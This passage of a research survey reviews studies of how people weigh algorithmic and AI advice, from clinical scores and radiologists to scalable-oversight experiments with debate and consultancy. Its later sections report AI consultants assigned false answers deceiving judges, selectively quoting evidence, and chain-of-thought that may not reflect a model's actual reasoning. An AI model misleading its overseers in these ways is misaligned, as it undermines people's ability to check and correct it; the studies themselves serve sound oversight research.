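| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors look poor on overall accuracy, partly because they were rightly more afraid of sending home a patient who was bleeding badly. But they had extra information. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical recorded facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only two. Alur and colleagues suggest that doctors learn things from talking to patients that the score leaves out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners.

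The test shows that the doctors had useful extra information, but not that they had much of it, since the swap made no difference in 956 of the 1,000 pairs. The test also doesn't show that an AI couldn't have the same information. It covers any algorithm limited to the nine facts, however sophisticated, but a language model that read the admission notes might find blood thinners mentioned there.

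Extra information is also worthless to a decision if it never changes what anybody does. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, make this objection to audits like ExpertTest. They define the value of consulting an expert as

the average of (value of the best action after hearing her − value of the action you would have taken anyway),

with both values worked out from the updated belief. In the earlier example of the $500 follow-up programme, moving the doctor from 20% to 40% had no such value, because she would have enrolled the patient either way.

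Shah and colleagues tested the idea with an AI model and five radiologists, who looked for five conditions in 500 chest X-rays. When the decision turned on whether a condition was more likely than not, a radiologist's reading tended to help the decision most in the cases where it most improved the prediction. The researchers then changed the stakes so that acting made sense only if the probability of the condition was above five-sixths. In 18 of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition, the estimated value of the reading fell to zero for every image. Even among the tenth of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most, the reading had no estimated value in about 97%. A hospital that sends its sharpest disagreements to a radiologist could therefore waste much of the radiologist's time. The objection is weaker against the emergency result, because the doctors' information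 had already affected whom they admitted.

### Choosing facts to suit the case

A doctor can ask one patient about blood thinners and another about the stairs in her home, while the Glasgow-Blatchford score uses the same nine facts for every patient. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) ask when this flexibility is worth more than a longer fixed list. In their model, a human evaluator gets only a few of the less usual facts about a person, but they are the best ones for that person. An algorithm gets many more such facts, but the same ones for everybody. Both draw the correct conclusions from the facts they get.

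A person who wants an accurate evaluation usually does better with an algorithm that sees more of the facts than with a human who sees fewer, even if those few are well chosen. When the outcome depends on a great many facts in a complicated way, and nobody knows beforehand which of them matter, even the best-chosen handful is unlikely to change the evaluation much. The expected benefit of choosing the facts shrinks to zero as their number grows. If the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, the algorithm can be the better choice with as few as 14 facts. The result reverses for a person whose payoff makes her averse to risk, because she may prefer an evaluator who learns less and so is less likely to give her a very low score.

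The result can fail when a few facts matter most and the person can report all of them, or when she knows in advance what a particular fact means, as with a broken leg. The model therefore supports overriding a rule because of a fact whose effect you already understand, but gives little support to the general feeling that a human would have appreciated your circumstances. It leaves out facts that the algorithm could never obtain. It also leaves out human error, and including that would favour the algorithm further.

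### Whether language models are consistent

Unlike the rules in these studies, a language model can take a broken leg into account if somebody mentions it, and it can ask one patient about blood thinners and another about stairs. But it doesn't automatically have the consistency that made the rules successful.

The same model can answer the same question differently. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen model 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different replies. The replies first diverged on his birthplace, which 992 gave as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. They differed because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that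 batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

To be consistent, a model must give the same answer to the same facts, however they are worded. Two doctors will describe the same patient in different words, and a model that gives the same answer every time to one doctor's chart may still give a different answer to the other's.

Irrelevant details can't affect a scoring rule's output because there is no place to enter them. Alur and colleagues cite evidence that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Similarly, a nurse's irritated remark might affect the output of a language model that reads the whole chart, but it can't change a patient's LACE score. In the bail trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, replacing the judge with a language model also made decisions less accurate. Models have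 improved a great deal since 2024, so that result is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

The doctor can measure part of the problem by running the AI twice on the same 100 patients and correlating the two sets of estimates. If the differences between runs are random, a single run's correlation with the outcomes equals that of an average over very many runs, multiplied by the square root of the correlation between runs. If the correlation between runs is 0.9, using a single run lowers the correlation with the outcomes by about 5%. If it is 0.6, the loss is about 23%, roughly the share that Goldberg's typical psychologist lost through imperfect fit, and she should average several runs before giving the answer much weight. She can repeat the test with reworded charts to see how much the phrasing matters.

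A hospital could also split the work between a language model and an ordinary formula, as Dawes suggests doing with people and formulas. The language model would read the notes and record a fixed set of facts, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, and the formula would combine them. This would lose some of the language model's ability to notice unusual combinations, much as Goldberg's models lost some of the psychologists' valid judgement. But a doctor who doubted the result could check each fact against the chart and redo the calculation.

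## Experiments on how people weigh advice when the adviser knows different things

A doctor usually can't redo an adviser's calculation, so she has to settle on a number using only her own estimate and the adviser's. Psychologists have studied this choice in the laboratory since the 1990s, mostly by asking volunteers to guess quantities such as distances and prices. Some recent experiments also vary what the adviser knows, or give the volunteer a fact that the adviser lacks.

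### How far people usually move

In the standard experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. Her weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that she closes. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 sets of data on 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. It takes 0.5 as the rational benchmark, because averaging two equally good estimates cancels some of the error in each. It also found signs of publication bias, so people may move even less than the published studies suggest.

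If the adviser is only as good as you are and your errors are unrelated, moving 39% of the way instead of 50% raises the average squared error by only about 5%. The loss is much larger if the adviser is better. In the earlier example, where the AI had four weighings and the doctor had one of her own, the best weight on the AI's figure was 0.8, which gave a variance of 0.8. A weight of 0.39 gives a variance of 1.64, so the doctor would do better to copy the AI, whose variance is 1.

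The average weight can also hide how people use advice. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) note in *Seeing Things Differently* that the weights typically cluster at 0 and 1, because many people either keep their own answer or adopt the adviser's. Suppose each person gets advice from someone equally accurate. If everyone moved 39% of the way toward the advice, they would remove nearly half of their squared error. If 39% of them adopted the advice and the rest ignored it, the average weight would be the same, but they would gain no accuracy, because each person would still be relying on a single guess.

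What people hear about an adviser affects how much weight they give the advice. Bailey and colleagues found that the average weight was 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested good advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Once the analysis accounted for these descriptions, the actual accuracy of the advice no longer predicted its weight. That is understandable, since participants usually couldn't see how accurate the advice was, but it means that a flattering description can lead people to give advice more weight even when it is no better.

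Some descriptions of an adviser give better evidence than others. Kumar and colleagues cite forecasting research by Önkal and colleagues (2017) that separates presumed expertise, based on an adviser's status, from demonstrated expertise, based on accuracy in earlier tasks. People give more weight to advisers with either kind. A hospital appeals to presumed expertise when it introduces its software as a "specialist diagnostic AI", and to demonstrated expertise when it shows doctors the software's results on their own ward.

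A leading explanation for why people give advice too little weight is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If so, they should give the advice more weight when they learn the reasons behind it, at least if those reasons are good.

### Seeing the jar from a better angle

Kumar and colleagues tested this with computer-generated pictures of jars. Each jar held cylinders, disks or spheres, and a virtual camera showed it from one of five angles, from directly in front to directly above. The best angle depended on the contents. From above, people could count the ends of the cylinders, but they couldn't tell how many disks were in a stack.

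In a first experiment, 100 people estimated the number of objects from one picture of each jar. In a second, 200 people chose which of two angles would give the better estimate, and their choices matched the angles that had produced smaller errors in the first. So people could tell who was better placed to judge, at least when judging only required looking at a jar.

The third experiment had 275 participants. Each estimated the number of objects, then saw an empty jar from the adviser's angle, along with the adviser's estimate. The researchers told 200 participants that the adviser was a person and 75 that it was an AI. In fact, all the advice came from people in the first experiment.

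| Objects | Easiest angle | Weight on "human" advice | Weight on "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders | Above | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Disks | Side | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Spheres | In between | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view. They were evidently comparing the adviser's view with their own. This explanation fitted the data better than assuming they considered only how poor their own view was, or only how good the adviser's was, by a factor of at least six and usually far more.

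Kumar and colleagues report that participants still moved too little towards the advice, whether the adviser's view was better, worse or about the same, and that the shortfall was smaller when participants thought the adviser was an AI. Their method makes the size of the shortfall harder to judge. For each estimate, they calculated in hindsight the weight on the advice, between 0 and 1, that would have come closest to the true number. Nobody could have known those weights in advance, and their average isn't the best weight to choose beforehand. In the weighing example the best weight was 0.8, but if the errors follow a bell curve, the hindsight weights average about 0.66. If the doctor had the four weighings and the AI had one, the best weight would be 0.2 and the hindsight average about 0.34. So the method probably understates how much further people should have moved when the adviser had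 the better view, and it could show a shortfall where there was none when the adviser had the worse one.

Averaging over all the angles gives another measure of the shortfall. The advisers came from the same kind of online panel as the participants and saw the same mix of views, so on average they should have been about equally accurate, and the best overall weight on their advice should have been near 0.5. Participants who thought the advice came from a person gave it about 0.11 less than that, while those who thought it came from an AI gave it nearly 0.5. The extra weight barely improved their accuracy, because a small change in weight has little effect when the two judgments being combined are equally good. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the average error for disks fell from 0.16 to 0.11 in the first group and from 0.15 to 0.10 in the second.

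The "AI" label raised the weight participants gave the advice by about a tenth, even though the quality of the advice was the same. Participants may have assumed that a computer counts more carefully, is better at geometry or has no ego to protect. Kumar and colleagues didn't ask them about this, and they gave no feedback, so participants couldn't discover that the AI's guesses were like a person's.

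A better viewing angle made the adviser more accurate, so someone who cared only about accuracy would have responded to it in the same way. Without the adviser's track record, she could have used the angle to judge how accurate the adviser was likely to be. The effect of the angle therefore doesn't show that people care about the source of an adviser's advantage for its own sake.

### When the person knows something the algorithm doesn't

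In the jar experiment, the participant had no facts to add beyond her own picture, but at work a person often knows something specific that an algorithm doesn't, such as that a festival is coming to town. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studied what people do with such facts. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Sometimes they also had valuable information that the algorithm lacked.

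The researchers expected people to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with much the same weights whether or not they knew anything the algorithm didn't. They call this naïve advice weighting. To see why it goes wrong, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas every week, and a festival adds 40. The shopkeeper tends to guess 10 too high, and she always takes the midpoint between her guess and the algorithm's.

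| Week | Algorithm | Shopkeeper's guess | Halfway | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 110 | 105 | 100 |
| Festival | 100 | 150 | 125 | 140 |

In an ordinary week she knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't, so she should copy it, but she moves away from it. In a festival week she has good reason to move away but doesn't go far enough. Any change to the fixed weight she gives the algorithm would improve one week and make the other worse. She should instead start from the algorithm's 100 every week and add the effect of the festival when there is one.

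Participants did lean towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This cut the error by 25%. In a third, they tried to get people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This cut the error by 34%.

These results are some of the best evidence that people using an algorithm need more than its record of accuracy. The shopkeeper could know how often the algorithm had been right and still not know whether its 100 already accounted for the festival. She could find that out from a list of its inputs. As in Elga's cloud-seeding example, it is a mistake to average two final answers when the useful step is to add a single missing fact.

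#### Asking only for the adjustment

An organisation can apply this advice through the question it asks. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, considered algorithms that use human judgement as an input. They suggest asking a person how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast because of facts it doesn't use, rather than asking for a complete forecast.

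They prove that the second question gives better predictions when people make random errors. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that private facts like the festival move sales up or down by an amount with a variance of 100. The shopkeeper judges their effect with a random error of variance 25, and she also handles the ordinary sales data carelessly, which adds another 75 to the error in a complete forecast. An algorithm can subtract its own forecast from hers to estimate the effect of the private facts. If it gives this estimate the best weight, the variance that remains is

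100 × noise / (100 + noise).

If she gives a complete forecast, the noise is 25 + 75 = 100 and the remaining variance is 50. If she reports only the adjustment, the noise is 25 and the remaining variance is 20. Her carelessness with the ordinary data no longer matters, because the algorithm handles those data.

If the forecaster were perfectly consistent, asking her for a complete forecast would work as well as asking her for an adjustment. The advantage of asking for an adjustment also shrinks when people are bad at judging the private facts. If the error variance of those judgments is 300, the remaining variance is 79 with the complete forecast and 75 with the adjustment. Ibrahim and colleagues found support for these predictions in experiments with students and online workers.

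The equivalent question for the ward doctor is how many percentage points she would add to or subtract from the AI's 40% for anything that isn't in the record. This question suits facts she can't easily type, such as the way the patient hesitated when asked about her pills. For facts she can type, the guru rule still applies if she trusts the AI's judgement of them.

#### Reminding people what the model can't see

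Telling people what information an algorithm lacks doesn't always help. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 people to predict house prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model used only five of them. It lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the materials and finish. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each one, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

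One group heard nothing about the facts the model lacked. A second read a notice at the start that listed them. A third read the same notice at the start and again beside every house, with the missing facts highlighted. The repeated reminders led experienced house-hunters, who had otherwise relied heavily on their own reading of the facts, to come closer to combining the model's prediction with those missing facts. They also led less experienced people to make more use of the rating of materials.

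In all three groups, people's predictions were closer to the true price than the model's, by an average of about $17,500 without any notice, $15,600 with one notice and $20,200 with repeated reminders. The improvement from repeated reminders over no notice wasn't statistically significant. Among less experienced people, the single notice made predictions worse, perhaps because they knew that the model was missing something but not how much it mattered. The repeated reminders seem to have prevented this.

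The notices may have had little to add in this experiment. With only eight facts to read and a dozen true prices to learn from, people without a notice also worked out that bathrooms and materials mattered. A doctor with a 200-page record and no quick feedback would have a harder time working out which facts matter. Every group also had the model's help, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with the model than they would have alone.

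Two participants used the same information in opposite ways. One said the model didn't help at all, "especially since they were missing information", and relied on the bathrooms and materials instead. Because the model lacked some facts, this participant also discarded the information it did have. The other worked out for herself the method that Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to teach: she started from the model's prediction, assumed that it was "taking an average stance" on the missing facts, and then moved the price up or down.

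Even the second strategy can go too far, because a model may have partly inferred the missing fact. Heating was one of the best single predictors of price in the data, but adding it back to the model raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, because the model could already infer most of that information from the other facts. An AI that hasn't been told that a patient lives alone may likewise have inferred it from a neighbour listed as the emergency contact. The doctor should adjust only for the part of her information that the AI hasn't already inferred. That part is hard to judge from a list of inputs, which is a good reason to ask a language model the question with and without the fact if she can.

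#### When both sides have something to add

Hemmer and colleagues hope that people and AI together can do better than either could alone, though they note that researchers have rarely seen this happen. They studied unequal information and unequal capability separately. To study unequal information, they had people estimate house prices using photographs as well as the usual table of facts. A person can add specific information from a photograph, such as that the kitchen needs replacing.

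Differences in capability are harder for a user to act on than differences in information. If the AI has no photograph, she knows from the start which part of the job to do herself. If she and the AI have the same photograph but one of them is better at judging kitchens, she needs to know which one, and probably for which kinds of kitchen. She can learn that only from outcomes or from someone who has studied them.

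Sometimes a system can tell the user that a case is unusual. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested messages about whether to rely on a model when some cases lay outside the range of its training data. It reports that using both warnings and endorsements cut the distance between people's predictions and the best possible prediction by 49%. Understanding why the model is good would let a user work out, among other things, where its record applies. These messages can tell her that even if she lacks that understanding.

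### Radiologists with an AI and a medical history

Findings from guesses about jars and house prices may not apply much to professionals who use AI in their own field. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 radiologists that separated the AI's contribution from information only the radiologists had. Each radiologist read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the image and an AI's probabilities, with the image and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, had only the X-ray.

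The radiologists knew this. They read about how the AI worked and how accurate it was, looked at its output for 50 example patients, and had to pass a comprehension test before starting. Only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate.

No definitive test exists for most of the conditions, so the researchers scored each reading against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results concern two findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and an abnormality in the central part of the chest around the heart. Measured against the five experts' opinion, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the experiment. The best combination of the AI's answers and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88, so the radiologists' answers contained useful information that the AI's did not.

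Giving participants the clinical history brought their probabilities 4% closer to the standard. Giving them the AI's answers brought their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the standard. This is surprising because the AI was more accurate than most of them.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's answers improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, and hurt the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. An ideal reasoner wouldn't lose accuracy in any of these groups.

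Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how people update their beliefs. In the best one, the radiologists make two mistakes. They give the AI's answer too little weight, and they treat it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. The researchers prove that giving good advice too little weight reduces its benefit but can't by itself make the advice harmful. The harm comes from the second mistake, a form of the correlation neglect described earlier.

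A person who always gives an adviser's evidence the same weight can follow the adviser too little in some cases and too far in others. Suppose that 20% of patients like this one have a cloudy area in the lung. The radiologist sees a faint shadow, recognises it as a fold of skin and puts the chance at 10%. The AI's estimate is 40%. If the AI examined separate evidence, she should move to about 23%, because its estimate is twice the usual rate. But if its estimate is based on the same shadow, she has already accounted for that evidence and should stay at 10%. If she gives the AI's evidence half of its apparent strength, she will say 15%, which is too low if the evidence is separate and too high if she has already considered it.

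These radiologists knew what the AI could see, as the people in the jar experiment did, but they didn't draw the right conclusion. They had to work out how much of the AI's doubt came from a shadow they had already explained, which is much harder than comparing two camera angles. Instructions saying that the AI used only the X-ray weren't enough for that. Knowing the source of an adviser's advantage helps only people who can use that knowledge to better judge how much weight to give the advice.

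Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the cases. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's answer, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's answer with their own reading, it would be best to send many more cases to radiologists who see that answer.

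The scoring standard is the weakest part of the study. Participants' accuracy was measured by how close they came to the judgments of five experts, who also had the clinical histories. If a history misled the experts, it could bring a participant closer to their judgments and further from the truth. The researchers tried several other ways of setting the standard and got similar results, but all of them rely on radiologists' opinions. The AI is also old and gave only probabilities. A current system could mark the shadow and suggest what it might be, so the radiologist could see that the AI's finding referred to the same shadow they had noticed.

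### Whether visible reasoning makes an AI seem more expert

Many language models now show users part of their chain of thought, the steps they write before answering. These steps might give a doctor the explanation that the radiologists lacked, or they might just make the AI look clever.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry about the second possibility. The steps a model shows may not reflect how it reached its answer, even if phrases like "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering" make it seem to deliberate like a careful person. Users also often see only a summary of the steps, sometimes written by a smaller model. Lack and colleagues cite evidence that giving an explanation can increase trust in an AI even when the explanation's content is random.

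The paper argues that human-like steps make an AI seem able to reason, so people can consider handing a judgement over to it. Whether they do depends on whether they also believe it reasons better or knows more than they do. Its example is that everybody can think, but you wouldn't ask most people to calculate a dose. The paper argues for a way visible reasoning could increase deference, but it doesn't claim that this necessarily happens, and it includes no experiment that measures whether it does.

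This would be simple to test with the standard method. Researchers would show participants the same advice with or without the steps and compare how much weight they gave it. Some of the answers would need to be wrong, because extra weight on good advice is no problem. If the steps raised the weight equally for right and wrong answers, they would have the same effect as an impressive title. If they raised it mainly for right answers, people would be learning something from them.

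Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their answers. That goes further than the evidence supports, because reasons can contain claims that the user can check. If an AI tells a doctor that it raised its estimate because of a potassium result from an hour ago, she can look up the result. She then knows that the AI had information she lacked, and it no longer has that advantage. But she learns nothing if the AI says only that it carefully weighed all the relevant factors, because that may sound thoughtful but gives her nothing to check.

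The house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since highlighting the source of an AI's extra information helped people more than a standard explanation did. Explanations seem more useful when they identify information the AI has and the user lacks than when they describe how the AI reached its answer.

### Changing only the stated reason

None of these experiments changes only the stated reason why the adviser is good while keeping the advice and its record of accuracy the same. In the jar study, advisers with a better angle also gave better advice. The "AI" label left the quality of the advice unchanged, but it changed who the adviser was and left participants to imagine why that mattered. Guo and colleagues came close by using two AIs that were almost equally accurate, but they varied the information the AIs had rather than what people were told about the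 AIs.

Kumar and colleagues propose future work comparing an AI that says it has a clear view with one that says it uses a sophisticated algorithm. Participants might assume that one is more accurate, so the researchers would also have to show everyone the same track record, such as the AI's errors on the last 100 jars. They could then tell one group that the AI had trained on millions of jars, another that it repeats a fixed counting method ten times, and a third that it has a second camera.

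If people gave all three the same weight, they would be acting as though only the record mattered. Different weights wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because the AI with the second camera probably makes errors that are less closely related to the participant's, which can change the best weight even when the records are identical. The researchers would have to say whether the AI can also see the participant's own picture, since that kind of difference moved the best weight from 0.8 to 1 in the weighing example.

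Once participants had settled into a habit, the researchers could run a harder test by covering the second camera, telling everyone they had done so, and continuing to show the AI's estimates. Participants who knew that the AI's advantage came from that camera would have a reason to rely on the AI less. Those who had heard that the advantage came from training or repeated counting would have much less reason to, even though all participants would see the same record on the last 100 jars, from before the researchers covered the camera.

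## Experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger AI

The advisers in those experiments had no reason to mislead anyone. People looking at jars gave honest guesses, and the radiologists' AI reported the same probabilities whoever was reading them. Language models, by contrast, are often trained on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one will reward both, so the model may learn to be convincing. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise more capable AI systems, have tested how well a judge can find the truth when the AI advising her may be arguing for a false answer.

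### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If one AI tells the ward doctor that two drugs are safe together, the other can describe the trial that found they weren't. An AI that expects this has less reason to make the false claim. The judge can be a person or, more cheaply, a weaker AI standing in for a person.

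In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline to compare debate against. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The main difference is that researchers usually assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time. They do this to represent the worst case, an AI that will defend a false answer as readily as a true one.

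A judge who simply adopts the consultant's answer will therefore be right half the time. To do better, she has to use the evidence the consultant reveals or find weaknesses in its argument.

### Judges who can't read the text

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. The judge saw the question and two possible answers but could not read the story. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help, and anyone with time to read the story could usually find the answer. The debaters' advantage therefore came almost entirely from information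 the judge lacked.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with stronger AI debaters, and with both people and AI models as judges. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

| Who argued and who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
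| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, an AI judged (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate had no advantage in the second row, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants were much better at deception, fooling the judge in 40% of the cases where they argued for the wrong answer. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current one can mislead.

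#### What a verified quotation can prove

A verified quotation lets the judge check some of what the AI knows from the source without reading all of it. She can be sure the quoted words are in the story, but she doesn't know what the AI left out. Suppose an AI tells the ward doctor that a patient is steady on her feet and quotes a physiotherapist's note as evidence. The doctor can find the note in seconds, but in a 200-page record she may never see a later entry about a fall in the bathroom. An AI arguing the other side would have a strong incentive to quote that entry.

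Omissions like this were the main problem in the human consultancies. Judges had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong. They missed it because consultants chose which parts of the story to show them, not because consultants showed too little overall. Consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for debaters.

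Khan and colleagues tested how quotations affect an AI judge's accuracy. The judge was most accurate when the debaters or consultants could present only quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, so on balance the arguments helped the side that was wrong. Accuracy fell further when they could only make arguments, because those defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. This gives a doctor reading an AI's explanation a reason to look at the passages it cites before reading the AI's comments on them.

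Human judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than those who read a fixed transcript. Judges' confidence, however, helped indicate when they were right. When the researchers kept only the verdicts that judges of fixed debates held with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

#### More persuasive advisers

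Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, since the AI with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness than its opponent, but they became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. A person who relies on a single AI therefore shouldn't defer to a new version more just because it argues better, unless she has another reason to think it argues only for what is true.

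The researchers doubt that these results would hold without verified evidence, because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, and the judge couldn't tell. They add that a stronger model may rely on what it learned in training, which is hard to verify with a quotation tool. The debaters' only advantage over the judge in this experiment was access to information, while a future AI may also be better at reasoning.

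### When the judge sees the same material

A capability gap is a difference in skill or understanding between an AI and its overseer when both see the same material. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared it with an information gap. They used nine sets of 128 questions, with AI models as judges. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In five, on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic, the debaters and judge had the same material. The last set combined text with images, which both could see.

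Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of question when the researchers assigned the answers the AIs argued for. When the article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with a debate between two strong AIs than they did alone. But all the judges, even the weakest, did best when they could read the article themselves.

Results were mixed when there was no hidden article. Of the two judges that were moderately weaker than the debaters, one did significantly better with debate than alone, and the other showed no clear difference. The weakest judge and a judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse with debate. These results fit the idea that an AI can pass on a missing fact much more easily than a missing skill. A judge can use a quotation as soon as she sees it, but if she can't follow a proof, she may not be able to follow an argument about it either.

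#### When the AI chooses its own side

Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than ordinary advice, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at the cases in which the consultant defended the answer it would have given itself. The consultant was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judges usually accepted its answer whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, the judges caught more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

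On the questions with a hidden article, the judges were more accurate overall with the single consultant. This can happen when a debate opponent talks you out of more right answers than it helps you correct. Suppose an AI is right on 88 questions out of 100. If its opponent helps you catch six of the 12 mistakes but talks you out of nine right answers, you end up with 85. Someone who wants as many right answers as possible may do better to accept the answers of one good, honest AI. Debate is more useful to someone whose job is to find the AI's mistakes, such as a developer who doesn't want to reward them in training.

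#### A critic that is allowed to agree

Part of debate's disadvantage in that comparison came from forcing the opponent to disagree. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this requirement. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a second copy, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker AI, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct.

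The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger AI with a weaker judge. In three, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. These judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones. The critic made no difference in the other two.

The stronger AI, acting as critic, solved more problems than the judge in all five pairings, but it helped only in the three where it was also better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those three pairings also checked what the critic said. In one of the other two, between 67% and 82% of the judge's correct verdicts involved some checking of its own when there was no critic, but only 16% to 31% did when there was one. The judge apparently treated the critic's opinion as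 a reason to stop checking. Elasky and colleagues can't say whether the critic's better judgment or the judge's checking matters more, because each pairing had both or neither.

In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's, about what they would have scored by copying it. So the judges gained mainly by deferring to a critic that was better than they were at judging solutions. A user can do the same only if she knows that the critic is better than she is, and to find that out she has to compare its answers and her own on problems with known answers. The researchers recommend running this test before relying on debate.

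They also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing. When judges saw only the opening statements, they gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A simpler version of debate is therefore to ask a second AI once for errors in the first AI's answer, and then check whatever it reports. It worked on problems that a computer could score, but the researchers leave open whether it would work for something like a treatment plan.

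The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. The proposed explanation is that strong judges can learn from watching the AIs argue against each other, while weak judges find it easier to verify an agreement than to pick a winner.

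### People judging claims about science

The experiments without a hidden text used AI models as judges, so it was unclear how well people would do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both human and AI judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, with no private text to read and no way to verify quotations.

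The study analysed 507 decisions by people recruited online, across five arrangements: a debate, a consultancy, a debate followed by a question on a related subject, and two kinds of group discussion. Participants first chose the statement they believed and said how confident they were. Those in the first two arrangements then read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
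|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | 58%, rising to 68% | 57%, rising to 73% |

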